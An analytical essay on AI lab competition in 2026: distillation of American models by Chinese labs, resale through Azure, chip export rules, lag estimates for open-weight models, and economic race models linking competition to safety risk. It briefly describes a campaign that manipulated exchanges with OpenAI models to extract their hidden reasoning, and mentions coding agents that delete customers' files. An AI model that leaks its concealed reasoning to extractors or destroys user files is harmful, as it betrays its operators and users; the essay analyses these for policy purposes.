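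OpenAI blocks most Chinese companies from using its models, but Microsoft has the right to sell them through its Azure cloud and doesn't apply the same restrictions. In June 2026, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was on track to spend $1 billion a year with Microsoft, mostly on OpenAI's models. *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* (Constantin, 2026) describes the Chinese market as one that OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to serve directly. Tencent, Meituan and Ant Group also buy AI models through Azure (凤凰网, *微软在中国拓展AI业务*, 2026).

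In November, ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend about $500 million more on OpenAI models through Microsoft's Azure, according to *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026). At the $2,400 a day that OpenAI's median researcher uses, that would cover about 830 researchers for a working year, though ByteDance may well want most of it for its apps. The talks angered OpenAI, and American lawmakers asked Microsoft for a briefing (CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026)). A lab's restrictions evidently achieve little if a partner can sell the same model without them.

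### Training on the leader's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Labs commonly and legitimately distill their own models, but the large American labs forbid customers to use distillation to build competitors.

Training on a stronger model's outputs can save a follower a lot of compute. In reinforcement learning of the kind Xiaomi used, a model that fails a task in all 32 attempts learns nothing from it. If the follower can get a stronger model's successful attempt, it can train its own model to imitate that attempt. The stronger model's reasoning is especially useful because it shows how to reach the answer, so OpenAI keeps the full reasoning hidden.

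OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models. The operators got the models to reproduce this reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with them, and did not break OpenAI's encryption or enter its databases. The earliest activity OpenAI found was in the first week of July. OpenAI attributed part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence for this.

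The American agencies go much further, accusing six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models and describing distillation as the core of the companies' strategy. The companies allegedly hid behind resellers called "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Some details in the advisory look careless. For example, the agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had copied by mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release it until September of that year. The general accusation is still plausible, since OpenAI and news reports describe similar behaviour.

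If the accusations are right, the copying was very fast:

- Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Moonshot, which the agencies accuse of using Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, was promoting K3 at a Shanghai conference on 17 July, 38 days later.
- OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. DeepSeek launched an upgraded model 44 days later, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about a week after that. Both relied heavily on Astra's outputs, according to people cited in The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs*. The dates are from Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026).

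Copying a model's answers doesn't reproduce the whole model, though. In July, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking ability, including whether it could turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026)). The gap may exist because Moonshot copied less material about hacking, or because American labs protected that material better.

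Copied skills can also return to the United States. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2.5 on an earlier version of Moonshot's Kimi. The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o, so some of OpenAI's work may have reached an American competitor through Moonshot.

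### Staff, publications and theft

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs, and California law voids most agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor. In July 2025, two leaders of the Claude Code team, Boris Cherny and Cat Wu, left Anthropic for the company that makes Cursor, then returned about two weeks later.

Meta's experience gives a better idea of the delay. In the summer of 2025 it hired dozens of researchers, many of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for a new superintelligence team. By September 2026, its Muse Spark 1.3 scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on the Coding Agent Index. That took roughly 14 months, and Meta also spent heavily on chips, so hiring looks like a slow way to catch up.

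Publication used to be just as important. Google researchers described the transformer in June 2017, and a year later OpenAI released its first GPT model, which uses that design. Labs now publish much less about how they train frontier models, though they still reveal some things for safety reasons. When OpenAI released its pretraining loss in November 2026, Jakub Pachocki acknowledged, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Competitors can learn from the figures how much improvement is possible, but not how to achieve it.

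The effect of theft is harder to measure. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026, but it is unclear whether the files saved anyone time. A lab that received a stolen copy of a finished model, as DeepCent does in the scenario *AI 2027*, would close most of its gap with the leader at once.

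### Finding the same thing independently

A rival may be able to reproduce an advance after learning only that it works. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but didn't publish the training method and hid the model's full reasoning. DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, 130 days later and published its method. The agencies say DeepSeek used distilled data for R1, so it may not have made the discovery entirely independently.

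Competition among the American labs is a clearer example. By 23 October 2026, about seven weeks after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied it on Epoch AI's general index (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Google has its own researchers, chips and coding agents, and nobody has accused it of copying Claude. Google would probably have caught up even if Anthropic had blocked every other channel.

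### How far behind the followers are

Several people have measured how far open-weight models trail. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day a publicly available commercial model reached it. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, does the same for each of 18 benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers general ability and task length, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers hacking.

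| What is measured | Source | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Raschka | December 2026 | 93 days, or about 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch Capabilities Index | Mozilla | September 2026 | About 4 months |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Mozilla | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Average of 18 benchmarks | Dborin | June 2026 | Just under 5 months |
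| Hacking | Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures are also rough estimates of China's lag, because Chinese labs make the leading open-weight models. They depend on the day of measurement, because the lag grows every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December.

There is little sign that the lag is shrinking permanently. In June, Dborin noticed that the lag on one popular index had been falling since 2024 and would reach zero on 3 December 2026 if the trend continued. On the average of all 18 benchmarks, however, the lag had stayed flat. On 3 December, Raschka put the lag at three months. Dborin and Raschka used different indexes, but the flat average was a better guide than the falling trend.

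According to Mozilla's figures, open models' time horizons double every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, but closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. I would be surprised if that happened, given how the earlier trend turned out.

Benchmarks may make followers look closer to the leader than they are, as Kimi K3's hacking score suggests. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. A lab that uses either model therefore gets real help with its own research.

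Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi. Amazon has no trouble getting American chips, so one explanation is that Moonshot copies American models and Amazon doesn't. Another is that Moonshot has better researchers.

### Holding back models and cutting off rivals

These lags compare models that the public can use, so they leave out the time a lab uses a model privately before release. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's staff had the model about three months before the public got the comparable Fable 5, and during that time ordinary competitors could not rent it or train on its answers. If leading labs usually have a model three months before the public does, followers are about six to ten months behind the agents that the leader's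 researchers use.

The restriction didn't keep the ability rare for long. By the end of September, Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, rivalled Mythos at hacking (Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Barry's figure of a six-to-seven-month lag supports this, since it would make GLM-5.3 about as capable as the best commercial models of March or April.

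Labs can also refuse to serve competitors. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing AI models, and in August 2025 it cut off OpenAI's ordinary access, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code. Less than a week later, OpenAI released GPT-5, which narrowly took the record on SWE-bench Verified. The cut-off came too late to affect GPT-5, and OpenAI already had its own coding agent by then.

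When one lab strengthens its protections, copiers may simply switch to another lab's model. DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly turned to GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards (IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026)). As long as the best models are roughly equal, a follower can copy whichever is easiest to access. The American agencies therefore want labs and cloud companies to share information about suspicious accounts. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. This could harm innocent customers, because a company that has just given Claude to all its programmers may also look suspicious.

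OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, treats copying as a safety problem and describes a defence that combines model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. The same measures protect OpenAI's business, so it would have reason to adopt them even if it cared only about safety or only about its business.

### Access to chips

A copied coding agent is of limited use to a lab that can't run many experiments. Chinese labs have got around American limits on chip exports by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. In November 2026, the United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including in Singapore and Malaysia. Banks promptly paused work on a $480 million loan for chips that ByteDance was to use in Malaysia.

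That month, unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Suppose Moonshot is always 64 days behind when it releases a model. Its lag then grows until the next release, so it would average about five months with a release every six months and about eight months with a release every year. Losing access would probably also increase the lag at release, since Moonshot would have fewer chips for training.

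American policy is inconsistent here. The new rule makes it harder for ByteDance to rent chips abroad, but ByteDance can still negotiate with Microsoft for access to some of the best models that run on those chips.

### What the delays suggest about the catch-up rate

In the simple model, a lead stays the same size when the catch-up rate, s, equals the feedback strength, k. The lag of open-weight models has stayed flat, so if k is about 0.06, s would be about 0.06 too, meaning followers recover about 6% of the lead each month.

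This needs two corrections, with opposite effects. Labs now make more than a month of ordinary progress each calendar month. If the lag stays at five calendar months while the leader's pace rises by half over a year, the lead grows from 5 months of ordinary progress to 7.5. That is about 3.4% a month, which would make s only about 0.03.

But the leader has advantages besides its agents. American labs have more chips than Chinese ones, so they would pull ahead even if everyone's agents were equally good. Let a be the extra months of progress the leader makes each month because of such advantages. The lead then changes at the rate a + (k − s) × G. The table shows how large s must be to hold a five-month lead steady when k is 0.06.

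| Extra progress per month from chips and other advantages (a) | Catch-up rate needed (s) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.26 |

A catch-up rate of around 0.1 seems a reasonable guess for the Chinese labs, though anything from 0.03 to 0.2 would fit the evidence. The rate can't be much higher, even though distillation takes only about six weeks. Kimi K3 was still 95 days behind when it came out, despite allegedly learning from Fable 5, so each round of copying must close only part of the gap.

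Among the American labs, s is probably higher. OpenAI took 86 days to match Fable 5 on the Coding Agent Index, and by then Anthropic's newer model was only slightly ahead. If only half of Anthropic's lead disappeared in those three months, s would still have been about 0.29. This is one episode, and lucky release dates may explain part of it. But 0.29 is far above any likely value of k, so Anthropic's agents would have to become much more useful for research before they could give it a permanent lead over OpenAI.

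Withholding a model lowers s, whatever the lab's reason. Suppose s is 0.10 for a Chinese follower, including 0.06 from renting and distillation, and the leader's other advantages add 0.2 months to its lead each month. A five-month lead then stays steady. If the leader withholds its best model and the follower has already learned what it can from the older ones, s falls to 0.04 and the lead grows to about 5.9 months after three months. Even if Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview purely for safety, it may have gained a similar advantage over its competitors because its own researchers kept using the model. A lab could avoid this gain by also withholding the model from its own researchers, as a waiting period would require.

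## Does one decisive capability make rivals race harder?

A capability that helps a lab win everything else gives rival labs a stronger reason to race for it, as long as each has a decent chance of getting it first. If one lab is far ahead, its rivals may give up instead, and the leader can then slow down. Economists have studied both cases since the early 1980s, mostly with models of companies racing for a patent.

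### One contest with a bigger prize

In the simplest model, a lab's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced this kind of contest in 1980, and *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) applies a version of it to AI companies.

Suppose two labs compete for the coding market, which is worth V to the winner. Lab 1 puts in effort x1 at a cost of c1 per unit, and Lab 2 puts in x2 at a cost of c2. Lab 1's expected profit is

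V × x1/(x1 + x2) − c1 × x1

Lab 1 keeps adding effort until another unit costs as much as it adds to the expected winnings, which happens when V × x2/(x1 + x2)² = c1. Lab 2 stops when V × x1/(x1 + x2)² = c2. Adding the two equations and rearranging gives the total effort:

x1 + x2 = V/(c1 + c2)

If the prize is 100 and each unit of effort costs either lab 1, total effort is 50. If Lab 2 has specialised in chat, so that a unit of coding effort costs it 3, total effort falls to 25. Both labs do less, Lab 2 because its effort is more expensive and Lab 1 because it faces a weaker rival.

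Now suppose the winner's coding agents also speed up its research, giving it an advantage worth 200 in other markets. The prize is then 300.

| Prize | Unit costs | Lab 1's effort | Lab 2's effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 and 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 and 3 | 18.75 | 6.25 | 25 |
| 300 | 1 and 3 | 56.25 | 18.75 | 75 |
| 300 | 1 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 150 |

Specialisation halves the labs' effort for either prize, but the link to other markets triples it, so the labs race harder than two equal labs would for coding alone. At these costs, the link outweighs specialisation if it is worth more than the coding market.

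The prospect of a decisive advantage can affect how hard labs race even if they think it is unlikely. If they care only about average profit, a 10% chance of an advantage worth 2,000 has the same effect as a guaranteed advantage worth 200.

### Where the extra 200 comes from

The 200 may come from markets the labs already compete for. Suppose it comes from chat and search, which are worth 100 each, and Lab 2 has low costs in both. If the labs compete for each market separately, they put 25 units of effort into each of the three, or 75 in total. If whoever wins coding automatically gets chat and search too, they put all 75 into coding, so effort on coding triples while total effort stays the same. The shift would still speed up AI progress if effort on coding agents helps research more than effort on chat or search does.

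The link also changes how much a lab gains by specialising. When the three markets are separate, Lab 2's expected profit is 118.75, nearly all of it from chat and search. When coding decides everything, its expected profit is only 18.75. If Lab 2 then becomes as good at coding as Lab 1, its profit rises by 56.25 to 75, and total effort doubles to 150. Without the link, the same improvement would raise its profit by only 18.75. I think a decisive capability makes a race harder mainly by giving labs a reason to stop specialising.

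These results depend on how long the winner's advantage lasts. Suppose the advantage in other markets is worth 10 in the first month. If it then fades at 4% a month, roughly the rate at which Chinese labs might close a gap, it is worth 10/0.04 = 250 in total. OpenAI's pursuit of Claude Fable 5 suggested a rate closer to 23%, at which the advantage would be worth only about 43. The whole prize would then be 143, and total effort at the unequal costs would be 36, less than the 50 that two equal labs would put into coding alone. The initial 10 is invented, but the comparison suggests that fast catch-up can remove most of the extra prize.

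### Adding a third lab

If n equally good labs compete for a prize worth V and each unit of effort costs 1, their total effort is V × (n − 1)/n. For a prize of 100, going from two labs to three raises total effort from 50 to about 67, but lowers the effort per lab from 25 to about 22.

A much weaker third lab stays out of the race, so it adds nothing to it. If two labs each have a cost of 1, a third enters only if its cost is below 2. Tripling the prize doesn't bring it in, because the two stronger labs triple their effort. To enter, the third lab has to become better or find cheaper compute.

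Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three frontier labs in a contest of this general kind. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable, and arriving earlier improves its chance of a commercial prize. In the model, the labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field when they choose separately, and 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff.

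The 18 months is an assumption, since Gan adjusts the model so that racing labs put half their compute into research. The model is more informative about what could make them do so. Impatience and each lab's disregard for the risk it imposes on others together provide only about a tenth of the incentive needed, so the rest has to come from the contest. If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Gan notes that in practice labs publish late and keep some research private.

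### Why a follower may give up

In these contests, every lab chooses its effort once, so a lab can't react to falling behind. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms that can respond to each other during a race. The first firm to complete a fixed number of steps wins the prize. In each round, a firm can quit, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost. It learns what its rival did only after the round.

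Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 8 and two steps cost 20. What the firms do depends on the gap between them:

- **Level.** Near the finish, both firms take two steps a round. Each has an even chance of winning, worth 50, so two rounds at a total cost of 40 are worthwhile but three rounds at 60 are not. With a prize of 300, they would keep this up for the last seven rounds.
- **One step apart.** The follower sometimes takes two steps, hoping that the leader will take only one. The leader sometimes takes two to prevent this.
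- **Two steps apart.** The follower quits, and the leader takes one step a round until it finishes.

The follower quits because it can't catch up in one round. Even if it takes two steps while the leader takes one, it is still one step behind. That position is worth nothing, because the cost of trying to catch up from there cancels out the expected gain. Raising the prize to 300 doesn't change this.

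Economists call this the discouragement effect. Here it cuts the pace of the race from four steps a round to one. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) has a similar result, in which the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

A follower stays in the race only if it might leapfrog the leader, meaning overtake it and become the favourite. In the example, it can do this because the leader sees its progress late. Fudenberg and colleagues show that as this delay shrinks to nothing, even a tiny head start makes the follower quit. AI labs can hide unreleased models for months, so a follower has some chance of catching the leader by surprise, but the leader can hide its progress too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses AI firms that have agreed to go slowly. It finds that cheating becomes more attractive the longer it takes before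 rivals can see a new capability, because the cheating firm can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

Luck can also let a follower leapfrog the leader. In another of the 1983 models, firms need a preliminary discovery before they can develop the product. The firm with less experience may make that discovery first, and its rival may then drop out. Similarly, a lab with slightly worse coding agents might be the first to work out how to train good research judgement, which would make its rival's lead in coding matter much less.

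### Why level rivals work hardest

A patent race ends when somebody wins, but AI labs earn money throughout and keep trying to overtake one another. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) presents a closer model, in which two firms improve their products one step at a time and a follower has to draw level before it can go ahead.

A firm's effort depends on how much more it would earn if it succeeded. When two firms are level and sell similar products, they undercut each other and earn little, so either would gain a lot from moving ahead (the escape-competition effect). A follower gains less from catching up, because it would then face the same price competition. It still has some reason to try, since it must catch up before it can take the lead.

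Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, simplify the model by limiting leads to one step, so a leader has no reason to work until its rival draws level. Let P be the leader's yearly profit and D the difference between that and a level firm's profit. A follower earns nothing, and copies its way level at a rate of h times a year without any effort. Effort is the average number of steps a firm's own research produces in a year, and an effort of e costs e²/2. If the firms aren't impatient, a level firm's effort, e, and a follower's effort, f, are

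e = √(h² + 2D) − h

f = √(h² + e² + 2P) − h − e

The table uses a P of 0.5. Level firms earn nothing, so D is also 0.5.

| Free catch-ups per year (h) | Effort of each level firm | Effort of a follower | Share of time spent level | Advances in the best product per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 17% | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 27% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 56% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 90% | 0.29 |

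Easier copying makes a lead less valuable, so level firms put in less effort. But it also brings firms level more often, and level firms are the ones that push the technology forward. Progress is therefore fastest when copying is moderately easy. This complicates the earlier calculation with the fading advantage, because when OpenAI catches up with Anthropic in three months, Anthropic's last win is worth less, but both labs are back in the position where they work hardest. The table's units are arbitrary, so it can't show whether copying between AI labs is above or below the rate that makes progress fastest.

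Specialisation has the same effect as softer competition in this model. Suppose level firms serve somewhat different customers and earn 0.25 each instead of nothing. With an h of 0.3, a level firm's effort drops from 0.74 to 0.47 because it gains less by pulling ahead. A follower's effort rises from 0.24 to 0.38 because catching up now earns it a profit.

Strong feedback from coding agents would make it harder for a lab to catch up the further behind it is. The 2000 paper by Aghion and colleagues includes a version with this feature. In that version, leaders and level firms do more research because a longer lead is safer, while followers do less. Firms also spend less of their time level with each other. So if labs are nearly equal, strong feedback should make them race harder until one pulls ahead, and the followers should then do less research.

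Some real-world evidence supports the step-by-step model. Aghion and colleagues studied the patents of 311 firms listed in London between 1973 and 1994. As competition in an industry increased, innovation rose at first and then fell. The gap between the best firm and the rest was also wider in more competitive industries, as the model predicts. But these were industries such as cars, steel and textiles, where a better product doesn't speed up the research behind the next one.

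### Whether the leader pulls away

If the leader works harder than the follower, its lead tends to grow, which economists call increasing dominance. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader does work harder, and both firms work harder as the gap narrows.

Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, find that the gap between two competing firms tends to move in whichever direction raises their combined payoff. Suppose a leader earns 30 and a follower earns nothing, and price competition would leave both with nothing if they were level. The leader would lose 30 if the follower caught up, while the follower would gain nothing immediately, so the leader has more reason to work. But if level firms specialised and earned 20 each, the follower would gain 20 by catching up and the leader would lose only 10, so the gap would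 tend to close.

A link between coding and other products strengthens the leader's side of this comparison if it raises the leader's profit without benefiting labs that are level with each other. But the result is only a tendency, since Budd and colleagues also found cases where the follower works harder even though every other effect favours the leader, because patterns of effort and changes in the gap can reinforce each other.

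A lead can also grow because a firm learns by making and selling its product. *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (Cabral and Riordan, 1994) studies two firms whose costs fall as they sell more. Under some conditions, the firm that is ahead becomes increasingly likely to make the next sale. Both firms can then end up worse off than if neither could learn.

For example, suppose two labs bid for a coding contract that costs $100 million to serve. Without learning, each would earn $10 million from later contracts. With learning, the winner would earn $30 million later and the loser nothing. Both labs would therefore bid as low as $70 million. The winner would lose $30 million on this contract and earn it back later, so neither lab would come out ahead, and the customer would pay $30 million less than the contract costs to serve.

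This fits coding agents only in part. Sales help a lab improve its agents by paying for compute and showing where the agents fail, but a lab's researchers can use its best agent even if nobody buys it. The model therefore supports selling below cost only as far as the sales improve the agent. Anthropic and OpenAI sold coding subscriptions at steep discounts, as the model would predict, but companies often use discounts just to attract customers.

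Laboratory experiments give the discouragement effect mixed support. In Kassab and Xie (2025), pairs of people invested in races with no fixed number of rounds. They invested most when tied, less when leading and least when behind. Another experiment, *Racing with uncertainty*, tested the 1987 model of the same name and found only limited support for it. Leaders didn't invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and followers didn't give up as the gap widened. People, including the managers of AI labs, may give up less readily than the theory assumes.

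### What the models predict for AI labs

| Model | Two or three nearly equal labs with strong feedback | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Single contest | Much more effort, because the prize is larger | Less effort than between equals, though a larger prize still raises it |
| Race in steps (Fudenberg and colleagues) | Very high effort, especially near the finish | Followers quit and the leader slows down, unless they can leapfrog it |
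| Step-by-step innovation (Aghion and colleagues) | High effort to escape competition | Followers try less; how hard the leader works depends on how easily they can catch up |
| Increasing dominance (Harris and Vickers) | Effort rises as the gap narrows | The leader works harder than its followers and tends to pull away |
| Learning by selling (Cabral and Riordan) | Prices below cost to win early sales | The leader may become more likely to win each new sale |

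In the models, nearly equal labs race hard. Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly equal in late 2026, and Google is not far behind, so a stronger link between coding and research would probably intensify the race among them. The models differ more on what a clear leader does. In some, it slows down once its rivals quit, and in others, it works to extend its lead.

### Where the assumptions fit AI badly

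In the race in steps, a follower quits when it expects to stay behind until the end, because only the first to finish wins the prize. AI development has no obvious last step, so a lab that falls behind this year can try again next year. Strong feedback could create something like a finish line by making one lab's research so fast that nobody could catch up. Labs that expect such a point would probably work harder as it approaches, and labs that don't would probably be less easily discouraged.

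Aghion and colleagues concede that letting only two existing firms innovate is a strong assumption. In AI, researchers can leave to found new companies, and a developer can start from an open-weight model, as Cursor did with Kimi. One of the patent models also assumes that a firm that drops out can never return, but Meta got back near the front in coding about 14 months after it began rebuilding its research team. A leader that relaxes because its rivals have given up could soon face new ones.

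**These models leave out outside investors.** Their firms weigh the prize against their own costs, but AI labs mostly spend investors' money, and investors may give more to whichever lab seems to be winning. That would lower the leader's costs relative to its rivals' and strengthen increasing dominance. Google, however, can keep funding Gemini from its other profits even when a follower in these models would quit.

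When labs bid for the same chips, they drive up the price, so their effort rises proportionally less than their spending. Suppose two equal labs each pay 1 per unit of effort, and the prize triples from 100 to 300. If the cost stayed the same, their total effort would rise from 50 to 150. If the extra demand doubles the cost, total effort rises only to 75, and much of the labs' added spending goes to chip makers.

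Labs disagree about how much a coding lead is worth. Suppose both have costs of 1, but Lab 1 thinks the prize is worth 300 because coding is decisive, while Lab 2 sees an ordinary market worth 100. If each knows what the other believes, Lab 1 puts in 56.25 units of effort and Lab 2 puts in 18.75. Lab 2 puts in less than it would against another sceptic because it expects to lose to a more determined rival. If Lab 1 then convinces Lab 2 that coding is decisive, total effort doubles from 75 to 150, and Lab 1's expected profit falls from 168.75 to 75. So a lab that believes in recursive self-improvement has a commercial reason not to tell its rivals, even though talking about it may help raise money.

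## Does racing on this capability raise the risk?

Racing to automate AI research probably raises the risk of a serious accident, because labs have less time to test and understand each model. But intense competition doesn't have to increase the risk. Labs could compete to build the most reliable coding agent, for instance, since customers don't want one that deletes their files. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability and the benefits of reliable systems can offset competitive pressure, so researchers have to establish its effect in each setting. At the frontier labs, competition has most clearly affected written safety promises so far. There is much less evidence that it caused the main accident of 2026.

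### Models in which labs can cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is given a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

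If a team wins safely, it gets a payoff of 1 and each other team gets 1 minus its own "enmity". A disaster gives every team 0. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster. The table shows the chance of disaster under the paper's formulas, starting from one case and changing one thing at a time.

| Case | Teams know nobody's skill, even their own | Teams know only their own skill | Teams know everyone's skill |
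|---|---|---|---|
| Three teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Two teams instead of three | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| μ = 1, so skill matters less than cutting corners | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| μ = 4, so skill matters more | 0% | 11% | 32% |

More teams, more enmity, and a technology that rewards cutting corners usually make the race more dangerous. When everyone's skill is public, the leading team's safety equals its lead in skill divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To match the leader's score, the second team would have to cut its safety to 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3. Letting the leader win also gives it 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it has no reason to compete. If the leader chose 0.8, the second team could match it with a safety level of 0.5, which beats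 the 0.4 it would get by losing.

If coding leads to everything else, a lab loses more when a rival wins, which has the same effect as higher enmity. The top labs are also nearly level in late 2026, so the leader has little room for caution. Both point towards more danger. But the percentages aren't forecasts for real labs, because the model assumes that the best score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. It also assumes that teams choose once and can't react to a near miss, and that no regulator or customer punishes a careless team.

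*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states for a military technology in which luck also affects who wins. Each unit of lead in performance multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^m, where m is the decisiveness of the race. If one of two evenly matched states cuts its safety by 0.2, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% when m is 1, but to 88% when m is 10. When the states have equal, known skill and an enmity of 1, both choose a safety level of 2/m, which means full precautions when m is 2, half when m is 4 and a quarter when m is 8.

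Strong feedback from coding agents would make a race between labs more decisive, because a small lead would be more likely to grow into a victory. Rapid catch-up by rivals would make the race less decisive. Because decisiveness affects risk, this is another reason the speed of catch-up matters.

Luck also changes what happens when rivals know more about each other. Rivals who learn that they are far apart may compete less, while those who learn that they are close may cut safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of everyone's capability is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive. Armstrong and colleagues usually find the opposite at high enmity, because their model has no luck and so its race is as decisive as possible. The newer model, by Emery-Xu and colleagues, still has only two competitors, who make one choice each, and in its basic form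 only the winner's precautions matter. The race becomes more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter too. That version is closer to AI, where labs that are behind still run powerful models.

### When better safety methods buy more speed

Labs may use a safety discovery to go faster. Suppose a new AI model has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, and a better training method cuts this to 5%. A lab under pressure may then build a more powerful AI model, which brings the risk back to 10%. This is called risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model by Robert Trager and others in which competition can wipe out the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. The exception is a lab already pushing performance as far as it practically can, where all of the benefit goes to safety because the lab can't use the breakthrough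 to go faster. Trager's model doesn't establish which case describes the frontier labs.

In Gan's illustrative example, three labs are racing, and the chance of catastrophe during the whole transition to AI that surpasses human scientists starts at 75%. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their pace, the chance would fall to 63%. But the labs respond by raising the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%, erasing about a quarter of the safety gain.

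Gan's model also treats the size of the risk separately from the reward for arriving first. If arriving early improved a lab's chance of winning by half as much, the labs would slow down and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%, while doubling the improvement would raise the chance of catastrophe to 81%. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from data, so these results are useful only for comparing one kind of race with another.

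*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports part of this theory. Its human participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. Economic models of the discouragement effect predict that a follower will give up, but a follower that gambles instead is much more dangerous. Because the rules of the game made unsafe choices faster, the experiment can't show how often real labs gain speed by being careless.

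### Why research automation is a special case

A race to build the best coding agent, like a race to build the best video generator, can lead to careless releases, but it can also speed up the rest of AI development. Suppose a lab takes six months to develop a new model, including two months of testing. If agents double the speed of research, the next model is ready in three months. Two months of testing would then take up most of the cycle, so the lab has to delay the release, test faster or run fewer tests.

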